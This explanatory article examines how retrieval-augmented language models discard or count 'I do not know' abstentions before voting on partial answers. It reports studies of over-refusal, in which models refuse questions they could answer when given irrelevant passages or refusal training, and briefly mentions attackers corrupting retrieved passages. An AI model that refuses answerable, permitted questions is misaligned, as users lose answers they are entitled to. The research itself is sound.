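# Discarding "I do not know" answers before combining answers in retrieval-augmented language models

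## Partial answers and abstentions in retrieval systems

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search step has fetched for it. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term. A model's own knowledge ends with its training, so it cannot answer questions about yesterday's news or a client's files. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls RAG the default way around this limit. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent Systems* (Weber, 2026) describes the form common today, in which software cuts a document collection into chunks in advance and converts each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of similar texts. The system then converts each incoming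 question the same way, picks the chunks with the nearest vectors and inserts them into the prompt. In newer "agentic" versions, the model itself decides what to search for and when to stop. Either way, the system ends up with one question and several passages, or units of retrieved text.

### One prompt or many

Most systems put all the passages into a single prompt and call the model once. This works with any model and lets the model compare passages, though models tend to use a prompt less well as it gets longer. Other systems call the model once per passage, with the same question each time. Each reply is a partial answer, and the system combines these into a final answer by voting, merging or selection, a step called aggregation.

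Separate reading is as old as RAG itself. One of the two models that Lewis and colleagues built computed how probable an answer was given each document alone, and then added the results up:

p(y | x) ≈ Σ p(z | x) · p(y | x, z)

x is the question, y is a candidate answer, z is a retrieved document, and p(z | x) is the weight that the search step gives to that document. The formula distributes each document's whole weight over possible outputs, so no document can abstain. Lewis and colleagues tried adding an empty "null document" for cases where the search had found nothing useful, but left it out because it brought no improvement. Many later systems combine finished text replies, which can include "I do not know".

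Designers have accepted the extra calls for several reasons, most obviously that some inputs are too long for the model to process at once. In *LLM×MapReduce*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024) used a model that could handle about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) on a benchmark whose inputs averaged more than 100,000. They split the inputs into chunks, queried the model on each chunk and merged the results. Their average score was 68.66, compared with 57.34 for GPT-4 without the chunking.

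Input limits are now a much weaker reason to read documents separately. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* lists a limit of one million tokens for Anthropic's current model. *ChunkRank* (Nautiyal, Bhatt and Nautiyal, 2026) compared separate reading with a single prompt, using Claude Haiku 4.5 and documents that fitted its limit. Separate reading got 36.0% of answers exactly right on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, and the single prompt got 35.0%. On the trivia set TriviaQA, the figures were 59.0% and 57.0%. Both results were statistical ties. On HotpotQA, where a question may require facts from two places, separate reading got 34.6% and the single prompt 55.1%, although *ChunkRank* deliberately cut those short documents into very small pieces. Length is still a reason to read separately with small models and with documents that exceed every limit.

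Even with longer inputs, one misleading passage in a joint prompt can sway the whole reply. Xiang, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, therefore isolate the passages, so that an attacker who controls two of ten can change at most two of the ten partial answers. Separate reading also shows which source gave which answer, so a system can trust some sources more than others. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, query each source separately and weight its answer by an estimate of how often that source is right.

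Answering from each passage or source separately requires one model call for each. With 1,000 sources, Hwang and colleagues' system processed about 627,000 tokens per question. To reduce that number, the system queries sources from most to least reliable and stops once four have returned something other than "I don't know". This cut the total to about 5,400 tokens per question, while accuracy fell only from 0.780 to 0.768.

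### Ten passages, four answers

If a user asks when the Sydney Harbour Bridge opened and the search returns ten passages, the system sends the model ten prompts. Each contains the question, one passage and an instruction to reply "I do not know" if the passage does not contain the answer. Three passages give the opening date, and the model replies 1932 for each. Another says that construction began in 1923. The model misreads it and replies 1923, which is an unsupported answer because the passage does not back it. For the other six passages, the model replies "I do not know", which is an abstention.

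In the discarding step, ordinary program code removes the six abstentions from the ten replies. This happens after the model has read the last passage and before anything compares the answers. Aggregation receives 1932 three times and 1923 once, and returns 1932. If the abstentions had counted as votes, they would have won six to three. The user sees "1932", with no sign that most of the passages produced no answer.

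Three published systems discard abstentions before combining answers. Xiang and colleagues instruct the model to say "I don't know" if it finds no relevant information. Their code extracts keywords only from replies without this phrase and counts those replies. The count helps set how many replies must share a keyword for it to reach the final prompt, and this threshold is lower when few passages yield an answer. Zhou and colleagues use the phrase "NO INFORMATION", which later stages of their system ignore. Nautiyal and colleagues drop empty answers before running any of their six selection methods.

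Hwang and colleagues give a real example, a question about the return date of a television series. Of six sources, three yielded "I don't know", two yielded November 2018, and one yielded November 2017, which was correct. A plain majority vote returned November 2018 with two votes, despite the three abstentions, so the abstentions did not count. The weighted vote returned November 2017 because the source for that date had a reliability estimate of 0.89, while the two sources for November 2018 had estimates of 0.26 and 0.32. The three sources that yielded "I don't know" had estimates of 0.80, 0.93 and 0.98. Three of the four sources with the highest estimates therefore contributed nothing, and neither final answer showed this.

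A system can label inadequate results instead of discarding them. *IntrAgent* (2026), a literature-review system, includes an entry for every chunk in its final prompt, with a YES or NO for whether the chunk was sufficient. *Retriever Portfolios* (2026) describes a system that produces one answer per search method and labels each as "evidence" or "guess". A second model call then chooses among them, preferring evidence, though it may choose a guess.

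### What an abstention can mean

In this example, the program records all six abstentions as "no answer", although the model abstained for different reasons. Three of the passages cover the bridge's tolls, the New Year fireworks and the Opera House, and the model correctly found no date in them. The fourth states the date deep in a long sentence, but the model missed it, which makes this a false abstention. The fifth says the bridge opened in the year the national broadcaster was founded, which gives the date only to a reader who knows when that was. The sixth describes the deaths of workmen during construction, and the model declined to answer because the subject triggered its safety training.

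*Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines abstention as the refusal to answer a query and groups its causes into three categories: problems with the query, including accompanying text that is irrelevant, insufficient or contradictory; problems with the model's knowledge; and conflicts between the answer and human values such as safety and privacy. The paper also allows for partial abstention, as when a model declines to answer but then offers a guess. Its scheme covers chatbots in general. In a system that reads passages one at a time, the first category presumably accounts for most abstentions, but the other two are also possible.

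The causes aren't cleanly separated inside the model either. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. For each of the three causes, the experimenters found a direction in these numbers. Pushing the activations along that direction made the model abstain more, and pushing them the other way made it abstain less. But pushing them along the direction for one cause also changed how often the model abstained for the others. The reply "I do not know" is therefore, on its own, weak evidence about why the model abstained.

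Some abstentions come from a filter rather than the model. Hwang and colleagues run every reply through AlignScore, a separate program that scores how well the retrieved text supports a statement. If the score falls below a threshold, their system replaces the reply with "I don't know". In the bridge example, this check might have turned 1923 into a seventh abstention, which would have been an improvement. Their system then treats every "I don't know", whether from the model or the filter, as a sign that the source is irrelevant to the question. That inference is correct for the fireworks passage but wrong for the fourth passage, which contains a date that the model overlooked.

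The prompt also determines whether the model has the option to abstain. *NOVA* (2026) prompts the model to sort passages into those that state an answer, those that share the topic but lack the answer, and those that are irrelevant. If no passage states an answer, the model is told to answer from its own knowledge and attach a confidence score. The model therefore gives an answer even when the search fails to find one, and only the score can indicate that failure.

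### One passage or the whole search

An abstention on one passage applies only to that passage's few hundred or few thousand words, while an abstention by the whole system, which is what the user sees, applies to everything the search retrieved. The two are easy to confuse because the wording is often identical. A system that discards abstentions and has no further rule will abstain as a whole only when every partial answer is an abstention. If nine partial answers are "I do not know" and the tenth is a bad guess, the system will still give an answer based on that guess.

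Nautiyal and colleagues measured both rates with an extractive reader, which can only copy a stretch of the text, and a generative model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which writes its own reply.

| Model and question set | Chunks with no answer | Questions with no answer from any chunk |
|---|---|---|
| Extractive, Natural Questions | 52% | 22% |
| Extractive, TriviaQA | 57% | 16% |
| Extractive, HotpotQA | 85% | 38% |
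| Generative, Natural Questions | 36% | 2% |
| Generative, TriviaQA | 51% | 7% |
| Generative, HotpotQA | 79% | 18% |

The generative model gave no answer for half of the TriviaQA chunks but left only 7% of questions unanswered. In every row, abstaining on a whole question is less common than abstaining on a chunk, though the extractive reader still left 16% to 38% of questions unanswered. The experiments used only questions whose answers appeared somewhere in the document, so the right-hand column counts failures to find an answer that was there. It does not measure how often the systems would abstain when the document contains no answer.

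Other designs treat abstention by the whole system as a separate decision. In the question-answering system described in *BITEM at the NTCIR-19 R2C2 Task* (2026), the model searches repeatedly and records claims with supporting quotations. If it finds no support for any answer, it raises a refusal flag. A controlling program then decides whether to end the search or have the model continue.

### Accuracy and coverage

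Whether discarding helps depends partly on which measure is used. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers. Accuracy over answered questions, which Wen and colleagues list as "reliable accuracy", is the share of those answers that are right. Accuracy over all questions is the share of all questions, including those the system abstained on, that it answers correctly. It equals coverage multiplied by accuracy over answered questions.

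Suppose two systems face the same 100 questions, and that for 20 of them no document holds the answer.

| | Cautious system | Eager system |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 62 |
| Wrong answers | 10 | 38 |
| Abstentions | 36 | 0 |
| Coverage | 64% | 100% |
| Accuracy over answered questions | 84% | 62% |
| Accuracy over all questions | 54% | 62% |

The eager system does better on the measure in the last row and much worse on the one in the row above. Wen and colleagues also give a measure that credits a system for abstaining where it should. If 16 of the cautious system's 36 abstentions fell on the 20 questions without an answer, it scores 70% on that measure and the eager system stays at 62%. An accuracy figure is hard to interpret without its coverage. A system can also answer correctly without a supporting document. When none of the retrieved documents held the answer, the system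 of Lewis and colleagues was still right 11.8% of the time on Natural Questions, using what the model had learned in training. Hwang and colleagues use "coverage" differently, for the probability that a source has relevant documents at all.

### Noise or evidence

The central question about discarding abstentions is whether they are noise about one passage or evidence about the whole search. A program loses information by dropping them only if they are evidence.

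Abstentions can be harmless or a sign that the collection lacks the answer, as some invented numbers illustrate. Suppose each passage yields an abstention 60% of the time when the collection holds the answer and 90% of the time when it does not, and that passages are independent. Six abstentions in ten are then about 22 times as likely if the answer is there as if it is missing, so the six in the bridge example are no cause for worry. Nine in ten are almost ten times as likely if the answer is missing. Real passages are not independent, since one search picked them and the same model reads them all, and the true rates vary with the collection and the model. But a higher share of abstentions still suggests a missing answer, and discarding them hides this. With six abstentions, the aggregation step receives three answers against one, while with nine it receives a single uncontradicted answer.

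## How a program recognises an abstention

A program can discard or count only the abstentions that it recognises. Models phrase abstentions in many ways, and some replies express doubt and give an answer in the same sentence. The program can therefore misclassify an abstention as an answer (a missed abstention), or misclassify a real answer as an abstention and discard it.

### Fixed phrases

The simplest method, which takes almost no computation, is to search each reply for the abstention phrase specified in the prompt, as Xiang and colleagues do with "I don't know". It is most reliable when a program, rather than the model, writes the phrase, as in Hwang and colleagues' support filter. A model may abstain in other words, such as "The passage does not mention the opening date", which the search misses.

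Small differences in typing can also make a phrase search miss refusals. *Refusal Is Not Scored* (Kashif, Sadek and colleagues, 2026) searched two sets of 360 chatbot replies for "I cannot", "I can't" and "I'm not able". In one set, Llama 3.1 wrote some refusals with a curly apostrophe, and a search for the straight one missed 20 of 91 refusals. All 20 were replies to prompts about North Koreans, so the error also distorted the study's comparison between nationalities. In the other set, the search flagged 67 replies, four of which a check by hand found were not refusals. The search also treated any reply under 50 characters as a refusal, a rule that would discard answers such as "1932" in a system that asks for short answers.

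Other comparisons with human labels give mixed results. In *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), which studies refusals to help with cyber defence, a list of patterns agreed with the human majority on 80.0% of replies and labelled too many replies as refusals. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching agreed with people on 90.0% of replies and a trained classifier on 96.3%, though this comparison left out replies on which the human annotators disagreed. Matching should work better when the prompt dictates one phrase than it did in these papers, where the models chose their own wording.

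Many of the wrong matches come from replies that object first and then answer. *Generative Models, Humans, Predictive Models* (2024) describes a remedy for yes-or-no questions in which the program searches for the answer before searching for the refusal. This relies on a short list of possible answers, which a question about a date or a name does not have.

### Probabilities, reserved outputs and empty answers

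A program can also check the probability that the model would write the phrase, and drop the passage if that probability is above a cut-off. One version of Xiang and colleagues' system does this. But a model may divide its probability among several wordings, so that no single phrase reaches the cut-off even when the model is almost certain to abstain. Some services also don't supply the probabilities. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, queried five models through a cloud service that returned empty probability fields on every call.

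LLM×MapReduce uses a reserved output, "NO INFORMATION", to mark an abstention. This phrase is unlikely to occur inside a real answer, so the program seldom discards an answer by mistake, but the model has to reproduce it exactly. An extractive reader avoids this requirement because it abstains by returning an empty answer span.

Blank or malformed output can also come from a technical failure. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, count as an abstention any output that their program cannot parse. On a set of 1,000 legal questions, this happened 40 times with one model and 30 times with another. Sadi and colleagues counted four blank replies as abstentions because the model had reached its length limit before writing any text, but excluded four failed server calls as missing data. A program that receives only an empty string cannot tell these cases apart. The distinction matters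 little if the program drops the reply, but matters more if it counts abstentions as evidence that the answer is missing.

### A second model as judge

A judge is a language model that reads the question and the reply and decides whether the reply is an abstention. It can recognise wordings that nobody listed in advance. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) compared three judges with human labels for *AbstentionBench*, a benchmark of questions that call for abstention. They labelled 300 replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, used half to develop the judge and kept the other half for the final test. In the table, precision is the share of flagged replies that were abstentions, and recall is the share of real abstentions that the judge flagged.

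| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.77 |

The accuracies are almost identical, and with about 150 test replies, each has a margin of error of about five points either way. The models differ more in their mistakes. Llama 3.1 8B missed about one abstention in six, while GPT-4o missed nearly one in four. But the figures imply that Llama 3.1 8B flagged roughly 9% of real answers as abstentions, against about 2% for GPT-4o. Kirichenko and colleagues chose the small model for its recall and low cost.

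A live system might do worse than this because it does not have the reference answers or the label stating whether the question called for abstention, both of which the judge's prompt included.

Newer judges can do much better. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents know when not to act, the judge's verdict differed from the human majority's on only 4 of 200 replies, and it missed no abstentions. Its developers had first revised the judge's instructions because an early version missed partial abstentions, where an agent blocks one step and completes the rest. It may also be easier to judge whether an agent went ahead with a task than whether a sentence contains an answer. As further precautions, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) lets its judge of short answers reply "unknown" when unsure and averages three attempts for the final grade. With ten passages, judging each reply once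 doubles the model calls to twenty, and judging each three times brings them to forty.

### A missed abstention in a vote

In the bridge example, the model abstained on six passages, answered 1932 on three and 1923 on one. A judge with a recall of 0.75 would miss 1.5 of the six abstentions on average, and one with a recall of 0.83 would miss about one. The harm to the final answer depends on how the program compares answers. If it compares exact text and each missed abstention is worded differently, each gets one vote and 1932 still wins with three.

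If the program groups replies by meaning, it counts the missed abstentions together, so three would tie with the answer 1932 and four would beat it. If the judge misses each abstention independently, the chance that it misses three or more is 17% at a recall of 0.75 and 7% at 0.83. The chance that it misses four or more is about 4% and 1%, respectively.

In practice, though, missed abstentions often have a common cause. If the model writes every "I don't know" with a curly apostrophe and the program searches for a straight one, the program misses all six abstentions. Because their text is identical, they count as votes for the same answer and outnumber the votes for 1932, so the user sees "I don't know".

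A missed abstention can also improve the result by accident. If nine answers are abstentions and one is a bad guess, a judge with a recall of 0.75 misses at least two abstentions 70% of the time. If the program groups the missed abstentions together, they outvote the guess. A designer who wants that protection would do better to count the abstentions deliberately than to rely on the judge's errors.

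Missed abstentions cause a further problem in systems that combine keywords. In Xiang and colleagues' design, if the program fails to recognise "The passage does not give the opening date" as an abstention, it extracts keywords from the reply and counts it as an answer. This can raise the number of replies that must share a keyword, and the correct date may then appear in too few of them.

Discarding a real answer does the most harm when few passages contain the answer. If three replies give 1932, losing one leaves the result unchanged, but if only one passage gives the date, a wrong decision by the judge removes the correct answer.

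### Hedges, caveats and denied premises

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, counts "I am not sure, but probably 1932" as an answer because the reply commits to one candidate. It grades a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one as not attempted, so a model gains nothing by listing guesses. Kirichenko and colleagues instead tell their judge to count a reply with enough uncertainty or caveats as an abstention, even if it also gives an approximate answer. The same reply can therefore be an answer on one benchmark and an abstention on the other. The rules differ because the first benchmark measures what a model knows and the second measures whether it signals doubt. A voting program needs the candidate answer, so the *SimpleQA Verified* rule suits it better.

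Some replies are borderline even under clear rules. Haas and colleagues had a model grade each reply ten times and examined those with the most inconsistent grades. One of these replies answered a question about how many years a character in the television series *Severance* had worked in his department. It said that the series gives no exact number but makes clear he had been there a very long time. Human annotators in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* similarly disagreed over requests for clarification, partial help and corrections of the question's premise.

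Two raters can also agree on the wrong label. Sadi and colleagues' rules classed a reply that only asks for clarification as an abstention, but their two raters marked many such replies as incorrect answers. Both raters had labelled 19 of these replies, and they made the same mistake on all 19. A later audit changed 247 labels.

It is safer to count a reply that denies the question's premise as an answer than as an abstention. If a user asks in what year the Sydney Harbour Bridge collapsed, "It has not collapsed" is correct. Kirichenko and colleagues' judge would class that reply as an abstention, which makes sense on a benchmark that rewards models for questioning false premises. But a system that discards abstentions would then throw away the correct replies and keep any year the model had misread in another passage. "The passage does not mention a collapse" is still an abstention, however,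 and a judge has only a few words to tell the two apart.

Kashif and colleagues recommend a third category for replies that begin with a disclaimer but then give an answer. A voting program could then keep the candidate answer and record the doubt separately.

### Discarding answers that sound uncertain

Some designers may prefer a simple filter that discards any reply containing words such as "probably" or "might". Sadi and colleagues asked five models 142 factual questions, each in a complete version and in one with a key detail missing. Hedged answers were right 36.0% of the time and unhedged answers 59.8%. Hedging is therefore some sign that an answer is wrong, but roughly a third of the replies such a filter discards might be correct.

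The models gave about 1,170 answers, of which about 200 contained a hedge. By the reported rates, a filter that discarded hedged answers would have removed roughly 128 wrong answers and 72 right ones, or one in nine of the right answers. Accuracy over answered questions would have risen from 56% to 60%. About 390 wrong answers, three quarters of the total, would have remained because they had no hedge.

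Those models answered from memory. Pham and Tran gave the model retrieved facts and had it write one part based on those facts and a separate part from memory. The table gives the accuracy of the part from memory, grouped by wording.

| Wording | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 79.9% of 626 | 70.9% of 1,025 |
| "I believe", "likely" | 41.7% of 120 | 51.2% of 484 |
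| "not sure", "possibly" | 28.3% of 99 | 30.0% of 237 |
| No hedge word | 58.7% of 1,758 | 61.1% of 712 |

Pham and Tran's system gave the model calibrated confidence estimates to put into words, so its hedges are probably more informative than ordinary ones. Even with these hedges, a filter that discarded Llama's statements marked "likely" or "possibly" would remove about 320 correct statements, more than a fifth of all the correct ones. Discarding only those marked "not sure" or "possibly" would remove about 70 correct statements and 165 wrong ones.

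Giving a hedged answer less weight in the vote seems better than removing it. An answer that is right 30% of the time can still help if another passage yields the same answer, since wrong answers often differ from one another. If the hedged answer is the only one, removing it leaves the system with no answer.

### Abstentions that the prompt causes

Detecting abstentions perfectly doesn't help if the model abstained when it could have answered. The prompt can cause such false abstentions. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (Ling, Liu and colleagues, 2025; since revised with newer models) tested three models on 1,000 logic questions. Each question asked whether a conclusion was true or false given some statements, and each had a definite answer. The models were given every question twice, once with the options "True" and "False" and once with "Unknown"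 added.

The extra option reduced accuracy by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose it 34.5% of the time. GPT-5.4-nano had the largest drop, from 61.9% to 23.2% on the harder of the two question sets. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite fell only from 88.0% to 79.2% on the easier one.

Ling and colleagues then repeated the questions on which the models had abstained, without the extra option. The models got about 66% right, which Ling and colleagues take as evidence that the models could have answered all along. But guessing alone gets 50%, and a model that knew a third of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 67%. On that reading, perhaps a third of the abstentions were false and the others reflected real uncertainty.

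Several obvious remedies help little. Replacing "Unknown" with an unrelated word, "Triangular" or "Cerulean", changed the abstention rate by at most 6.2 points, so an unusual reserved output is unlikely to prevent the problem. When asked again, the models abstained in all three repeats on 66.1% of the affected questions. When asked for their reasons, they attributed at least 94.6% of these abstentions to the question being unanswerable. The written reasoning may be more useful, since a separate classifier found the correct conclusion there in 40.6% of the affected cases, even though the final output was "Unknown".

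It isn't clear how strongly this applies to a model reading passages. On multiple-choice exam questions, adding "Unknown" never reduced accuracy by more than 4.2 points. In the Gemma family, instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests, led to more abstention, but this effect largely disappeared in the two biggest models. But reading a passage resembles the logic questions in one way, since the text may not settle the answer. Ling and colleagues did not test open questions about passages.

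Removing the "Unknown" option would be a poor solution, because the model would then have to produce an answer from every irrelevant passage. The option also worked as intended in the experiment, where models chose "Unknown" far more often when it was the correct answer. A designer can measure how often the option makes the model miss an answer by running the prompt with and without it on passages that contain the answer.

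### Refusals caused by irrelevant passages

The text around the question in a prompt also affects how often a model abstains. In *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (AAAI 2026), Zhou, Huang and colleagues first sampled 16 answers per question from each model without documents, and classed the questions it knew well enough as ones it should answer. They then put passages into a single prompt, choosing irrelevant ones that resembled the question in wording and meaning. They recognised refusals by combining a judge, a check for the exact correct answer and a filter for refusal words. The table gives their results for Qwen-2.5-7B.

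| Passages in the prompt | Refusals, all questions | Refusals, questions the model should answer | Given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | 0% | 41.1% |
| Ten irrelevant | 36.3% | 35.5% | 16.8% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 0% | 0% | 86.3% |

With ten irrelevant passages, the model refused to answer more than a third of the questions it could answer from memory. Zhou, Huang and colleagues call this over-refusal. If the system should answer only from its documents, these refusals are correct, because none of the ten passages held the answer. They are a fault only if the designer wants the model to fall back on its own knowledge.

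For a system that discards abstentions, the questions the model answered are a bigger concern than those it refused. Given only irrelevant passages, the model still answered 63.7% of the questions, and five in six of those answers were wrong. A detector that looks for abstentions will let these answers through. When one of the ten passages was relevant, the model stopped refusing and got most answers right. Reading the passages separately removes this benefit, because the model sees each irrelevant passage without the relevant one.

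Training a model to refuse more often can also make it refuse questions that it should answer. R-tuning, one such method, teaches the model to write "I don't know" to questions that it previously got wrong. With ten irrelevant passages in the prompt, it raised refusals on the questions that the model should answer from 35.5% to 67.8%. A variant that trained the model with irrelevant passages in the prompt lowered them to 27.0%. When the prompt included a relevant passage, the original model refused none of these questions, the R-tuned model refused 6.6% and the variant refused 17.1%. These refusals are false abstentions by any definition, and a program that discards abstentions will discard them along with the correct ones.

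## What removing abstentions does to a vote

Once a program has recognised the abstentions, it needs a rule for counting them. It can treat "I do not know" as one more candidate, which wins if it gets the most votes. It can discard the abstentions and return the most common answer among the remaining partial answers. Or it can require an answer to win more than half of all partial answers, including abstentions, so each abstention still raises the number of votes needed without supporting any answer.

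Committees and parliaments also have to decide how to treat abstentions. Under simple majority rule, a proposal needs more than half of the votes cast. Under absolute majority rule, it needs more than half of everyone entitled to vote. Dougherty and Edward (2010), in *The Properties of Simple Vs. Absolute Majority Rule*, note that the two rules treat absences and abstentions differently. Vermeule (2007), in *Absolute Majority Rules*, argues that the absolute rule is better under plausible conditions, partly because it protects majorities against strategic behaviour by minorities. A RAG system that discards abstentions usually applies a looser rule than either, since an answer needs only more votes than any other answer.

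### Three rules, three results

The television question from Hwang and colleagues shows how much the rules can differ. They built the sources, so they knew each one's true reliability, the probability that its documents on a question are factual. Reliability was 0.84, 0.99 and 0.94 for the three sources that yielded "I don't know", 0.26 and 0.29 for the two that yielded November 2018, and 0.86 for the one that yielded the right answer, November 2017.

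| Rule | Votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Abstention is a candidate | "I don't know" 3, November 2018 2, November 2017 1 | "I don't know" |
| Discard abstentions | November 2018 2, November 2017 1 | November 2018 (wrong) |
| Majority of all six replies | Four needed, and no answer has more than 2 | No majority |
| Discard abstentions, weight by reliability | November 2017 0.86, November 2018 0.55 | November 2017 (right) |
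| Abstention is a candidate, weight by reliability | "I don't know" 2.77, November 2017 0.86, November 2018 0.55 | "I don't know" |

Only one of the five rows gives the right answer, the one that both discards abstentions and weights the sources. Weighting without discarding gives the abstentions even more weight, because the most reliable sources happened to have nothing on the question. In practice the system has to estimate each source's reliability. It multiplies each estimate by the number of sources and subtracts one, which widens the gap between good and bad sources. With the estimates for this question, November 2017 wins by 4.34 to 1.48.

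When votes are unweighted, the choice among the three rules can change whether the system answers, but not which answer it gives. An answer given in more than half of all replies has more votes than the abstentions or any rival answer, so it also wins under the other two rules. An answer that beats both the abstentions and its rivals still beats its rivals after the program drops the abstentions.

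Discarding gives the highest coverage of the three, and its effect on accuracy depends entirely on how many of the extra answers, which a stricter rule would have withheld, are right. The extra answer was wrong in the television example but right in the bridge example, where 1932 had three votes out of ten.

### When discarding loses nothing

Bayes' rule, which gives the effect of evidence on the odds between two hypotheses, shows when a program can safely ignore abstentions. Suppose A and B are two possible answers and the passages are independent. Then

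P(A | replies) / P(B | replies) = P(A) / P(B) × the product, over all passages, of P(reply | A) / P(reply | B)

Each abstention contributes the factor P(abstention | A) / P(abstention | B). If the model is equally likely to abstain whichever answer is true, this factor is 1 and the abstention has no effect on the comparison. For example, the model would abstain on the passage about the New Year fireworks whether the bridge opened in 1932 or 1923.

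Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns a vote between two options, one of which is right. If the voters decide independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. *On Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention* (2025) points out that the theorem assumes that everyone votes, or at least that the decision to vote does not depend on which option the voter prefers.

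Hwang and colleagues' benchmark meets this condition by design. Each source has documents on a given question with probability 0.6, regardless of its reliability and of the right answer. On average, at least three of six sources will lack documents for 46% of questions, so the three abstentions in the television example are not unusual, and they don't help choose between 2017 and 2018.

The three remaining replies are enough to make that choice. In the benchmark, a source that is wrong about a question gives one of nine wrong answers at random. The source with reliability 0.86 is therefore about 55 times as likely to answer November 2017 when that date is right as when November 2018 is right. The two weak sources together favour November 2018 by a factor of only about 12, so the odds are almost five to one for November 2017, which agrees with the weighted vote.

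The condition fails when a source would probably have mentioned one answer but not the other. Suppose a user asks what year a minister resigned, the candidates are 2019 and 2021, and one source is a newspaper archive that ends in 2020. If the minister resigned in 2019, the archive very likely has a report, so the model might abstain only 20% of the time, compared with 95% if the minister resigned in 2021. A single abstention then favours 2021 by almost five to one, and discarding it loses that evidence.

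Researchers who study rumours have used silence as evidence. *The voice of silence* looks at people who do not repost a claim on social media. They may not have seen it, may find it dull or may doubt it. Because they may doubt it, their silence is some evidence against the claim, so the paper's method uses missing reposts as well as posts.

Abstentions can also be more common on one side. Ghalme and Meir (2024), in *Condorcet's Jury Theorem with Abstention*, model an election in which the two candidates' supporters face different burdens in voting and overestimate how much one vote matters. If that estimate depends strongly on the margin of victory, neither candidate is sure to win, however large the electorate, unless nearly everyone abstains. Retrieved passages could produce a similar imbalance. If the right date tends to appear in dense technical documents and the wrong one in short, clear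 web pages, the model will abstain more often on the documents with the right date, and retrieving more passages may not correct this.

### One answer and nine abstentions

Even when abstentions don't affect the comparison between two answers, they still affect how likely it is that no passage contains the answer. Suppose a system reads ten passages, gets nine abstentions and one answer, X, and has to decide how much to trust X.

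Assume that the question has ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand. There is a 50% chance that no passage contains the right answer. Otherwise, the documents cover the question, and each passage independently has a 30% chance of being relevant. The model's replies have the following probabilities.

| Reply | Relevant passage | Irrelevant passage |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.85 | 0.01 |
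| Abstention | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Any of the nine wrong answers | 0.05 | 0.09 |

On an irrelevant passage, an answer is a random guess, so each of the ten possible answers has a probability of 0.01.

The next step is to find the probability of each reply when the system does not know whether a passage is relevant. If the documents cover the question:

- abstention: 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.90 = 0.66
- right answer: 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.262
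- one particular wrong answer: 0.3 × 0.05 / 9 + 0.7 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0087

If no passage contains the answer, every passage is irrelevant, so the probability of an abstention is 0.90 and the probability of any particular answer is 0.01.

To compare the three hypotheses, we multiply the prior probability of each by the probability of the reply X and the probability of nine abstentions under that hypothesis. The probability of nine abstentions is 0.66⁹ ≈ 0.0238 if the documents cover the question and 0.90⁹ ≈ 0.387 if they don't.

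| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability of X | Product without abstentions | Product with nine abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents cover the question, X is right | 0.05 | 0.262 | 0.0131 | 0.00031 |
| Documents cover the question, X is wrong | 0.45 | 0.0087 | 0.0039 | 0.00009 |
| No passage contains the answer | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.00194 |

Dividing each product by its column's total gives the final probabilities. A program that discards the abstentions and treats X as the reply to the only passage it read should assign X a probability of 0.0131 / 0.0220, or about 60%. A program that keeps the abstentions should assign X a probability of 0.00031 / 0.00234, or about 13%. The probability that no passage contains the answer is 23% for the first program and 83% for the second.

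The nine abstentions do not affect the comparison between X and the other nine answers. In both columns, the first row is about 3.4 times the second. Removing the abstentions loses only information about whether the documents contain an answer.

The size of the gap depends on the assumptions. If the collection is good and the prior chance that no passage contains the answer is only 10%, confidence in X is 75% without the abstentions and 50% with them. False abstentions also narrow the gap. If an overcautious prompt makes the model abstain on 60% of relevant passages and answer correctly on only 35%, confidence is 39% without the abstentions and 25% with them. The gap is smaller because the model then abstains often whether or not the documents contain the answer.

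The assumption that the model abstains on 90% of irrelevant passages is realistic only for some systems. Hwang and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B abstained on 51% of TriviaQA questions when it had only irrelevant documents. The support filter described earlier raised this to 91%. Without the filter, the model gave the right answer 26% of the time, presumably from memory, and an unsupported wrong answer 23% of the time. The calculation leaves out right answers that come from memory rather than from a passage.

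Under these assumptions, two matching answers out of ten are good evidence, though a single answer is not. If two passages yield X and the other eight yield abstentions, confidence in X is 98% when the abstentions are discarded and 84% when they are counted.

None of the three voting rules makes this distinction. Discarding abstentions returns an answer in both cases. It also returns one for 65% of the questions that no passage can answer, because that is the chance that at least one of the ten replies is a random guess. Requiring a majority of all ten replies is too strict, because the right answer would get six or more votes on only about 2.5% of the questions that the documents cover. Making abstention a candidate rejects both the single answer and the matching pair. A quorum can set a threshold between these extremes.

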